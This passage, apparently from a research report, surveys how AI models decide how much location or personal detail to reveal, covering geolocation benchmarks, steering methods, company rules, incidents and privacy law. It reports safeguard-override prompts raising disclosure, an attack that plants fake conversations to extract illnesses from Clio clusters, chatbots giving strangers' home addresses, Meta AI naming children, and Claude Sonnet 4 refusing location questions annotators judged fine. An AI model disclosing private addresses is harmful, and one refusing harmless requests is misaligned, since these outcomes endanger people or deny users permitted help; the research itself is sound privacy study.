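The table below gives results for five of the models. *Over-disclosure* means the answer was more detailed than the annotators' label, and *under-disclosure* means it was less detailed. The last two rows show how fixed rules would score, based on label counts from *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,198 of the photos.

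| Model or rule | Matched the label | Over-disclosed | Under-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Always withhold the location | 40.5% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Always name the exact place | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |

The best model beat the rule of always withholding by only nine percentage points. The ranking of the models also means little, because o3 averaged 44.4% and GPT-4.1-mini 50.2% in three reruns.

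GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels about equally often, but their mistakes differed. GPT-5 mostly gave too much detail and Claude Sonnet 4 too little. Claude's mistakes would be much safer for the woman outside her home, though a traveller with a holiday photo would prefer GPT-5's. Many of GPT-5's mistakes were also large. Their average size implies that it named an exact place for about half of the photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld completely.

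Over-disclosure here measures how specific an answer is, whether or not it is true. GPT-5 placed only 28.7% of all the photos within a kilometre of the right spot, so many of its overly specific answers must have been wrong. Those answers risk error harm instead of exposure harm, since they could send someone to the wrong address.

Making the models more cautious across the board would reduce over-disclosure but increase under-disclosure. Yang and colleagues compared how five OpenAI models treated photos with and without a visible face. A visible face made the models slightly more cautious, but it had a much larger effect on the annotators. On photos with faces, three of the five models over-disclosed far more often than they under-disclosed. On photos without faces, all five under-disclosed more often than they over-disclosed.

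Models that are better at working out where a photo was taken aren't reliably better at deciding how much to reveal. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-4.1, which matched 46.3% of labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less confident about the location and so withhold it more often. If so, some of their apparent discretion comes from this uncertainty and will disappear as models improve.

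The researchers also measured usefulness by how close each answer came to the true location. This measure is unfair to cautious models, because a refusal, or an answer too vague to map, counts as the largest possible error. A model that followed every label would have to withhold about 40% of the locations, so it could place at most about 60% of the photos within 200 km. GPT-5 placed 48.6% within that distance, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 13.5%. Claude was clearly too reluctant to answer, but the measure would also have penalised it for refusals the annotators wanted.

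### Follow-up questions

A user who gets a vague answer can ask for more detail. Yang and colleagues simulated this with photos that didn't seem intended to show where the photographer was. They first asked an open question, then asked for the country, and then for the specific place, with a best guess if the model was unsure. o3 gave an exact location for 34.7% of these photos after a single question and for 97.2% with the follow-ups. GPT-5's rate rose from 47.5% to 91.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 5.4% to 6.8%. Prompts designed to override the models' safeguards also made most models disclose more, although o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 largely resisted them.

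If "Portugal" was the right answer to the first question about the woman's photo, it was still the right answer to the third. Although the models were in one sense only doing what the user asked, the photo hadn't changed and the user had given no reason for needing more detail.

Most of the exact locations that o3 gave under this questioning were wrong. By the end it had named an exact place for nearly every photo, but only 30.7% of its answers were within a kilometre of the truth, compared with 25.0% after one question. The follow-up questions made o3 much more likely to name an exact place but only slightly more accurate. A stalker who pressed it for the woman's address would sometimes get the right one, but more often a place that had nothing to do with her.

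### Multiple choice and written rules

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to choose among the three levels in a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 chose the same level as the annotators for 64.7% of the photos, compared with 45.3% when it wrote its own answers. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 can recognise the right level but fails to act on it.

However, the multiple-choice version included a summary of the annotators' rules and their six preliminary questions. Without them, GPT-5's score fell to 49.0%, less than four points above the score for its own answers. With the rules but not the six questions, it scored 54.8%. Most of the difference between its multiple-choice score and the score for its own answers therefore came from telling GPT-5 what the annotators were looking for.

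This suggests that a company could improve its chatbot's choices by explaining what it wants. Examples also help. Yang and colleagues reduced GPT-5's over-disclosure by 24.9% by showing it three similar photos with their correct labels before asking about a new one. Written rules did less for the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested. Adding a privacy policy to the instructions raised the share of matching answers from 47.3% to 48.8% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, but lowered it from 38.7% to 35.4% for a version of Llama 3.2.

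### Steering a model towards the right level

Chen and colleagues tried changing what happens inside the model instead of its instructions. They used four small open-weight models and split the VLM-GeoPrivacy photos into 717 to build their method, 238 to adjust it and 243 for the final test.

As a model processes a photo and a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model began its answer. They first used a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and rounds the total to one of the three levels. They chose the weights that best fitted the annotators' labels. On the test photos, the probe matched the labels 57.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, about ten percentage points more than the model's own answers did. It also matched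 the labels more often than the answers of the other three models did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the right level of detail that the answers don't reliably express. But the probe learned from 717 human labels, so the result doesn't show that the model had already worked out the right level. The hidden states may only record that a photo shows a face or a famous building, and the probe may have learned from the labels how annotators treat each.

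The second component, the *router*, chooses a level for each photo. To build it, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the photos with each label. They then found a direction, a, that runs roughly from the average for "exact place", through "country or city", to "withhold". A new photo with hidden state h gets a score for how far it lies in that direction from the overall average, h̄:

```
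u = (h − h̄) · a
```

Two thresholds turn the score into a level. For Qwen3.5-4B they were about 0.06 and 0.37. A photo that scores 0.5 gets "withhold", one that scores 0.2 gets "country or city", and one that scores −0.3 gets "exact place". This router chose the annotators' level for 65.0% of the test photos, compared with 58.4% when the researchers simply asked the same model to choose. Averaged over the four models, the figures were 61.5% for the router and 44.9% for asking.

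The router did worst at the middle level. For the Llama model, the two thresholds were 2.5401 and 2.5480, so hardly any photo could have scored between them. A router like this mostly gives either the exact place or no location, so it rarely gives the coarse answers that make limiting detail better than refusing.

The third component, the *steering vector*, pushes the answer towards the chosen level. The researchers collected the model's ordinary answers, sorted them by how specific they were, and averaged the hidden states in each group. Subtracting the average for country-or-city answers from the average for withheld answers gives a vector, v, that points towards saying less. Doing the same with exact answers gives one that points towards saying more. As the model writes each word, the software adds a multiple of the appropriate vector to the hidden state:

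```
h′ = h + α · v
```

The number α sets how hard to push. If the router has chosen "country or city", the software adds nothing.

| Treatment of Qwen3.5-4B | Matched the label | Over-disclosed | Under-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Router and steering vector | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Router's level stated in the prompt | 65.4% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
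| Steering with the annotators' level | 73.9% | 25.7% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning here means further training on 605 example answers written to fit the labels. It beat steering by 5.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B, or 14 of the 243 test photos. It also did better than steering on Llama, but worse on the other two models. Fine-tuning sometimes damaged unrelated abilities. One model's score on general questions about images fell from 75.6% to 43.9% after fine-tuning, but only to 75.0% with steering.

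The simplest practical method worked best for Qwen3.5-4B. It kept the router but replaced the steering vector with a written instruction to answer at the level the router had chosen. This matched the labels 65.4% of the time. On the other three models, steering worked better than the instruction. Qwen3.5-4B is the newest of the four and probably follows instructions better, so steering vectors may add little to the chatbots people use now.

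The last row of the table shows the results when the researchers replaced the router's choice with the annotators' label. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and nearly all of those were too specific. One reason is that the method doesn't intervene when the right level is the country or city, so the model can still name an exact place.

Steering also became less reliable when users pressed for detail. The hidden state depends on the question as well as the photo, so a more insistent question can change the router's choice. With one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, over-disclosure rose from 16.9% to 56.4% after repeated requests. Rebuilding the router with examples of such requests lowered it to 33.3%.

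### Photos of homes

VLM-GeoPrivacy contains few photos like the woman's. When Yang and colleagues had a model sort the photos by their main sensitive feature, it put only 2.5% in the categories for private homes and their surroundings.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu et al., 2025) had already introduced DoxBench, a dataset in which such photos are much more common. The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in California, including more than 100 staged scenes that imitate what people post online. Some show a person in public, some a home, and some a person at home. The researchers asked models for an address and counted how often the first guess was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right spot. GPT-5 was that close for 17.4% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for people who had no special training but could search the internet. The Claude models gave a usable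 address for less than a quarter of the photos.

DoxBench prompts models for an address, so it shows what a stalker could get more than what a model would choose to reveal. Somewhat reassuringly, the models did worse on photos of homes than on photos of people in public. But instructions to protect privacy weren't a good defence, because models given them refused too many harmless questions and still answered too many risky ones.

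Chen and colleagues adapted their steering method to DoxBench by turning the benchmark's risk categories into levels of detail. Photos of homes were labeled "withhold", photos of people in public "country or city", and harmless photos "exact place". Steering raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B's answers that matched these labels from 13.9% to 37.0%, and the best of the four models reached 44.0%. But 65 of the 101 test photos were labeled "withhold", so a chatbot that never gave a location would have scored 64%.

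### Journalists' tests and newer models

Journalists have tested photo location as a user who wants an answer would. In PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), a writer gave ChatGPT a picture of an ice hockey match. It correctly named the Alfond Arena in Orono, Maine, after identifying the teams from their shirts and noticing a sign for Bangor's airport.

The investigative group Bellingcat ran a larger test in June 2025, using 25 of its staff's holiday photos, and repeated it two months later with 20 of them. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints the results of the second round. Answers were scored from 0 for no attempt to 10 for correctly identifying somewhere as specific as a neighbourhood or landmark. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. On one photo of a city street, GPT-5 gave the wrong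 country, while the older model identified the street.

On this scale, giving the exact location of a political protest in a photo would score 10 and refusing would score 0. Yang and colleagues would count the exact location as over-disclosure and the refusal as correct. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, since Bellingcat's investigators need to verify pictures and the people in the protest photo may need to stay hidden.

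Bellingcat's test also shows that a coarser answer can be more accurate. One photo showed a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Most of the older models correctly placed it in the Netherlands, but many then wrongly picked Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel.

Larger tests show the same pattern. *GeoCloak* (2026) used Luo and colleagues' step-by-step questioning method. GPT-5 got the country right for 98.8% of photos, the state for 91.3%, the city for 32.2% and the street for 13.5%. A confidence threshold of 80% would usually have stopped it at the state if its confidence matched its accuracy.

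The newest model in Yang and colleagues' test was GPT-5 from August 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Shi and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, guess where photos were taken, and it came within 25 km for 58.5% of them. Half of its guesses were within about 9 km, but some were so far off that the average error was 521 km.

The test measured what the model could infer, not how much it would choose to reveal. Newer models may choose better, because they follow instructions more closely and companies may have trained them to be more careful. But they may also disclose more, because they can name the street in photos where older models could name only the country. GPT-5 scored low even though it is good at locating photos, which is a reason not to assume that models' judgement will improve by itself.

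### Making text less specific before a model reads it

People can also limit detail by changing the text they give a model, so there is less to infer. As the Reddit study showed, deleting obvious identifiers isn't enough. A tool that removes place names would miss the commuter's "hook turn". Rewriting the phrase as "waiting at an awkward junction" would keep the complaint without the clue.

Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*, trained a model to make personal details less specific. For example, it can replace "16-year-old girl" with "teenage girl". Human judges found that the rewritten text kept most of its usefulness but reduced the privacy risk only moderately. Mendes and colleagues suggest using the same kind of model on a chatbot's replies, so that a moderator could make a reply less specific instead of blocking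 it.

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), from the same team as the Reddit study, describes a way to anonymise text using language models. One model tries to infer facts about the writer and lists the clues it used. Another makes those clues more general, and the process repeats. This protected writers better than commercial anonymisation tools did and damaged the text less. In a study with 50 people, most preferred the results to those of the commercial tools.

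The method works best when the writer can make their point without the revealing detail. The commuter can complain about traffic without mentioning a hook turn. But a woman who asks what to eat with gestational diabetes can't hide that she is pregnant without changing her question, because the condition occurs only in pregnancy.

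## How do AI companies and platforms set the level of detail?

AI models often choose the wrong level of detail without instructions about it, so the rules their makers set matter a lot. Few of those rules set how specific an answer may be. Rules for chatbots mostly restrict what kinds of inference a model may draw, whom the inferences may be about, or what wording the model may use. Limits on breadth and group size are more common in other products, such as age checks, advertising tools and reports on how people use chatbots.

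### Inferences from voices

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode that ran on GPT-4o, which processed speech directly instead of reading a transcript and could therefore make inferences from how people sounded. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides these inferences into two categories. "Ungrounded" inferences are about traits that can't be determined from audio alone, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, politics or criminal history, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse to make them. The second category covers traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. The model could answer questions about these if it hedged, for example by saying that someone "sounds like" they have a British accent.

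An early version of GPT-4o handled such questions correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. That score combines refusals with hedged answers, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes were guesses about intelligence or blunt statements about accents. OpenAI has since retired the model from ChatGPT.

Hedging an answer doesn't make it coarser, because "they sound British" and "they have a British accent" describe the same people. "A native English speaker" would be coarser, since it also fits Americans and Australians. The hedge may remind a careful listener that the model could be wrong, but an employer who doesn't want to hire foreigners can still act on a correct guess.

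The ban on ungrounded inferences also protects mainly against error. If a later model could reliably detect depression from a voice, that inference would be grounded, and the reason for refusing it would disappear even though its reliability would make it dangerous.

OpenAI had a separate rule about naming speakers. The model was allowed to identify someone from what they said but not from the sound of their voice. It was supposed to name Abraham Lincoln when asked who was speaking in a clip of a stranger reciting the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse when the clip was of a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% during training, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%. In its published 2024 instructions for Claude, Anthropic similarly told the model to behave as if it couldn't recognise anyone's face.

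### The privacy rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's main rule about personal information is that none of its models may give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. The rule is in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, and users and developers can't switch it off. Whether something counts as private depends partly on context.

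The examples are mostly about contact details. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the model should give her office number. If the user then says they meant her personal mobile, the model should refuse and offer the office number again. The model should provide a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, presumably because estate agents want strangers to call them. But it should not compile the home addresses, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company called Acme, even if those details have leaked.

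The mayor's two phone numbers are equally detailed, but she published one for callers and gave the other to friends. That difference matters under contextual integrity. Shortening a number to its area code wouldn't help, because the user couldn't call it. OpenAI's solution is to offer the user another way to reach the same person.

Another part of the document covers material that users supply. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it, and a refusal counts as a violation. OpenAI reasons that reformatting the information adds very little risk because the user already has it. Similarly, naming the neighbourhood told the stalker nothing if he already knew it. The spreadsheet still adds some risk because it makes it easier to call a thousand people.

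These rules apply less clearly to the woman's photo. The stranger supplied the picture but not the address, and the exception for supplied material doesn't let a model fill in missing parts of restricted content. Her address would probably count as private information. But all the examples above concern facts that somebody has written down, so they give little guidance on facts the model infers, and they don't settle whether it may name her city.

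That version of the document dates from October 2025. OpenAI updated it in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover teenagers, unsupported premises and other matters, and mention no change to the privacy rule. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that its released models don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do.

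### Safe completions

The nearest thing to coarsening in OpenAI's rules for chatbots is *safe completions*, a training method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned which requests to answer and which to refuse. With safe completions, the model's answer is scored for helpfulness and for safety, and the two scores are multiplied to set its reward.

Suppose the stranger asks where the woman's photo was taken. Giving the street address might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. Refusing might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Answering "Porto" might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A model trained on such scores would learn to name the city. In September 2025, OpenAI also updated the Model Spec to recommend safe completion as the style of refusal. In the Acme example, a bare "Sorry,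 I can't help with that" breaks the rules, because the model should suggest a way to contact the company while respecting its employees' privacy.

OpenAI developed the method mainly for subjects like biology and computer security, where a general explanation can be useful without giving anyone instructions for an attack. The training doesn't seem to extend automatically to photos. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, but in Yang and colleagues' test it still gave more location detail than the annotators thought appropriate for almost half of the photos.

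### Usage policies and product incidents

Other companies' usage policies from 2024 and 2025 mostly cover what users may try to do. Google banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Anthropic banned collecting private contact details, health data or biometric data without permission, and xAI told users not to violate anyone's privacy. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models was the most explicit about attribute inference, barring users from inferring private or sensitive information about people's identity, health or demographics unless they had a legal right to do so. None of these rules treats a person's city differently from their street. They also bind the user, and someone already planning to stalk a woman is unlikely to follow them.

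A policy for users also does little if the product answers anyway. In December 2025, the news site Futurism asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten and former home addresses for another seven. The former addresses put whoever lives there now at risk of error harm.

*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a different kind of incident, which Meta's AI caused in September 2026. Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her young daughters. The girl's face was visible, but Robins didn't name her and told Dupré that she had never published her children's names on that account. On Facebook, Meta's AI displayed the suggested question "Who's the child passenger?" under the video. When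 Robins clicked on it, the AI named the girl and her sister, who wasn't in the video. In response to another suggested question, it gave both girls' ages, which it had worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements. Much of the material came from relatives, including a grandmother who had posted a picture of one of the girls as a newborn.

Each of those posts revealed only a little, and the family had scattered them over several years. The software combined them and suggested the questions, so a user could find the children without looking for them. Robins was asking about her own family, so her experience doesn't show what the software would have told a stranger. Still, a rule about the person probably suits this case best. A product that never identifies children in other people's videos would have protected both girls, while a rule that allowed their first names and an age band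 would have protected them much less.

### Ages from faces and accounts

Companies that sell face-analysis software can limit detail by changing what the software reports. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its service would stop estimating people's emotions, age and gender, along with features such as facial hair and makeup. The change applied to new customers immediately, and existing customers had a year to adapt. Microsoft said that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, so inferring them from a face is ungrounded in OpenAI's sense. It objected to the other estimates because customers could use them to stereotype people or discriminate against them. But it kept these functions in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people, so it accepted the same estimates for blind users that it withheld from other customers.

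Amazon's rival service, Rekognition, still estimates age, but it reports a range instead of a single number. The range mostly reflects uncertainty in the estimate, and it varies from photo to photo. Suppose one picture of a man gives 26 to 36 and another gives 32 to 42. If both ranges are right, he is between 32 and 36, so someone with enough pictures may be able to narrow his age to a few years.

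Fixed bands don't have this weakness, because every correct answer about a person on a given day is the same. Apple and Google began offering app developers fixed bands in 2025, partly in response to American state laws that the next section covers. In Apple's system, a developer chooses up to three cut-off ages, and if the parents agree, the app receives only the band a child falls into. Google's standard bands are 12 and under, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over. The information comes from the user's account, so the app doesn't have to estimate it.

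Repeated checks of a user's age band can reveal their exact date of birth. If an app checks a girl's band every day and the answer changes from "13 to 15" to "16 to 17" on 9 May, she turned 16 that day. To hide the date, the operating system has to delay the change by an unpredictable amount or make it on a date other than her birthday.

ChatGPT's age prediction has only two outcomes, under 18 or adult. It estimates which applies from signals such as the times of day when the person is active, and if the estimate is uncertain, the person gets the teenagers' version. OpenAI began introducing age prediction widely in January 2026 to withhold some features available to adults from teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17.

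"Under 18" is about as coarse as an age can be while still being useful. But a coarse output doesn't limit the information used to produce it, which includes months of a person's behaviour. It can even lead to the collection of finer detail, because an adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by submitting a selfie or an identity document to a verification company. The identity document contains an exact date of birth, which the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

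### Minimum audience sizes in advertising

Online advertising platforms were using group-size thresholds before today's chatbots existed. Advertisers choose the kind of person they want to reach, and the platform reports how many people saw the advert without naming them. In 2010 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova showed that Facebook's advertising system could reveal facts that users had hidden. She targeted an advert using details that together matched only one person, such as a workplace, a university and a town, plus a guess about a hidden fact, such as the person's age. If Facebook reported that anyone had seen the advert, the guess was right.

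Facebook responded by discouraging campaigns that would reach fewer than about 20 people. An advertiser could get around that by creating 20 fake accounts that fitted the same description as the person they wanted to reach. The group would then be large enough but contain only one real person.

A minimum audience size can also limit what an advertiser sees without limiting whom the advertiser can reach. By 2021 Facebook's advertising tool no longer displayed audience sizes below 1,000, but it still delivered adverts to smaller audiences. José González-Cabañas and colleagues tested this by aiming 21 campaigns at three members of their own team, using only interests that Facebook had assigned to them. Nine campaigns reached only the intended person. LinkedIn is stricter and doesn't run a campaign unless its audience has at least 300 members.

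### Clio's clusters

AI companies face a similar problem when they study their own users. Anthropic wants to know what people use Claude for, but their conversations contain medical worries, legal troubles and company secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to learn general patterns without having staff read the conversations.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wants done, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Claude writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster. Finally, a model scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2. A woman's question about what to eat with gestational diabetes might appear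 only as one of several hundred conversations in a cluster titled "diet during pregnancy".

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and began running studies for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the first three, for groups at Stanford and Oxford and for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations. Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, in some cases to hide how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

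The appendix also discusses how small a group can be. Anthropic counts it as a privacy failure if someone can narrow a cluster down to a small set of identifiable people, but doesn't fix the size of that set. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a romantic relationship. This improves on a single threshold for every topic, though it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reviews the clusters.

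Readers can also recover some hidden counts by subtraction, as with the epilepsy patients in North. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures rate user frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, the remaining conversation must be in the hidden "high" category. Anthropic doesn't regard this as harmful unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

The clusters also lose some accuracy. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial, and the clusters will exaggerate how often problems occur. Claude's descriptions can also make a cluster sound more alarming than the conversations in it. Such a cluster may give the public a false impression of the group even if it protects each user's identity.

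### Tests of Clio's privacy

Before publishing the three studies' clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They didn't identify anyone, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source program because the cluster's description had kept some of the program's distinctive phrasing. Anthropic says it will substantially raise its minimum cluster sizes in future studies.

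*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion because it assumes a stronger attacker. This attacker can plant fake conversations among the real ones, much as an advertiser could create fake accounts to fill an audience. The researchers built a local copy of Anthropic's system rather than attacking the live one, and mixed invented medical conversations with about 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's illness.

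When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer about the illness in 17% of cases, and all of those answers were right. In those cases, an AI guessing from the same three facts without seeing any clusters would have been right about 24% of the time. With the open-weight Qwen models, which Clio's instructions weren't designed for, the attacker got a confident answer in 65% of cases, and 98% of those answers were right.

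The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack produced a confident answer in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's actual studies included even more conversations.

The attack extracted an illness from 163 cluster descriptions across all the models, and Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common facts. Like the chatbot that described the anonymous blogger, the check judged each fact separately.

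Anthropic considers the attack possible but wildly impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and most of the planted conversations wouldn't be in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know about a study in advance, and that people already flood Claude with conversations for other malicious purposes.

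Sampling seems to be the strongest part of Anthropic's case. If a study samples one conversation in 400 and the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get enough of them into the sample. Even then, the target's own conversation would have only a 1-in-400 chance of being sampled, whereas in the experiment it was always present. Someone who talks to Claude about their illness every day would be more exposed, as would users of a rarely used product that Anthropic sampled heavily. The critics aren't disinterested either, since Kairouz works at Google and helped to design a rival system. But they are right that Clio's safety depends on the attack being inconvenient, which is harder to check than a mathematical guarantee.

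A less adversarial test suggests that accidental leaks are easier to prevent. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) hid unique strings of text in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations and then looked for them in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and using software to delete anything resembling personal data reduced the leaks to zero. However, the test could only detect text copied word for word, so it would have missed a summary that described someone's illness in different words.

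OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations is designed to reveal less. According to Annamalai and colleagues, classifiers assign conversations labels that OpenAI wrote in advance, and OpenAI publishes only figures that cover at least 100 users. No model writes free text about a cluster, so a private detail is less likely to appear in a description. However, the system can't report uses that nobody anticipated, and finding such uses is Clio's main attraction. Fake users could still help fill a group of 100, although nobody has demonstrated this on OpenAI's system.

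### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

The rival system that Kairouz helped to design, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea with differential privacy. The Google researchers added noise at each step where a single conversation could otherwise affect the result. The software uses noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters that seem too small. For each remaining cluster, a model picks a few keywords per conversation from a prepared list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations, so it can't repeat anything that somebody wrote in one.

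Liu and colleagues tested this on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the results with those of a simplified Clio. The first column of the table shows the sum of the ε values of all the steps, following the composition rule. Topic coverage is the share of the simplified Clio's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Total ε | Topic coverage | How often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary |
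|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest and strongest private settings. The topics that disappear are probably the less common ones, although Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which. Companies often most want to hear about rare uses, for example because a few people are doing something dangerous. Even ε = 5 is a fairly weak privacy guarantee, since one conversation can make a result about 148 times as likely.

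Although the judge preferred Urania's short, general descriptions, they were only slightly better than the alternative, and neither kind summarised individual conversations well. When the judge scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4.

Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio, because noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into a description. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time with Claude models and 100% of the time with Qwen models. Those settings are much looser than the ones in the table, and Annamalai and colleagues used them mainly to compare Urania with Clio. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so a man who asks about his illness in ten conversations has only a tenth of the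 protection, for the same reason that a household of ten needs ten times as much noise.

Clio and Urania are also limited because each cluster describes one thing at a time. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know which symptoms people mention to a medical chatbot and which tests doctors suggest for each. A cluster called "questions about symptoms" is too coarse to answer that, and so are separate counts of symptoms and tests, because neither shows which tests go with which symptoms.

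Their own system, also from Google, sorts conversations under several headings at once and divides broad categories into narrower ones. It publishes a table of artificial records whose overall patterns resemble those of the real records, with a differential privacy guarantee. The researchers had an AI answer questions about a public collection of chatbot conversations using only what each system had published. The AI answered 12.7 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly with the new system than with the best older one, averaged over several privacy settings. The new system still did poorly on questions about long conversations that move from one topic to another.

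## Where do laws draw the line between coarse and fine?

Some American laws set the level of detail with an exact number, such as 20,000 people for a postcode area in medical data or 1,850 feet for a phone's location. European law uses fewer numbers and mostly depends on whether information is about an individual, whether someone could identify that person, and what the information reveals about them. A description can therefore be coarse enough for an American rule and still break a European one.

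### Medical records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers medical records held by American hospitals, doctors and insurers, and the firms that handle data for them. Its *Safe Harbor* method lets them release records after removing or coarsening 18 kinds of identifier. The regulation, reproduced in OHSU's *Patient identifiers from HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2018), requires them to delete most of these, such as names and phone numbers, but lets them keep coarser versions of place, time and age.

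| Fact | What the released record may show |
|---|---|
| Place | The state, plus the first three digits of the postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them (otherwise 000) |
| Dates of birth, admission, discharge and death | The year |
| Age | The exact age up to 89, then a single group for 90 and over |

These limits would have stopped Sweeney from finding Governor Weld's records the way she did. His birth year, his sex and the first three digits of his postcode, which cover Boston as well as Cambridge, would have matched thousands of people. If one person in 80 was born in a given year, about 125 women in the smallest area the rule allows would share that birth year. Very old people are much rarer, so the regulation groups everyone aged 90 or over together and requires the removal of any birth year that would reveal such an age.

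Unlike k-anonymity, the rule counts the residents of an area, not the matching records in a file, so a hospital can apply it without analysing its data. But it restricts only the facts on the list. A released record can still give someone's occupation, number of children and exact diagnosis, and an area of 20,000 people may have only one 52-year-old beekeeper with epilepsy.

The regulation has two protections against this. The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying characteristic. Health Information & the Law's *De-Identified Health Information* explains that the hospital also must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. This condition is fairly weak, because a hospital that never tests what an AI agent could find out from its records may truthfully have none. Once a record passes, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and the hospital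 can give it to anyone. The alternative to Safe Harbor is a statistical method, in which an expert has to conclude that the risk of identification is very small. This can allow more detail, but somebody has to look at how the details combine.

### Precise geolocation

Several American states give extra protection to a person's location once it is specific enough. California defines *precise geolocation* as data derived from a device and used, or intended to be used, to locate someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Other states use 1,750 feet, according to the law firm BCLP's *Precise Geolocation*.

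```
1,850 ft ≈ 0.564 km     π × 0.564² ≈ 1.00 km²
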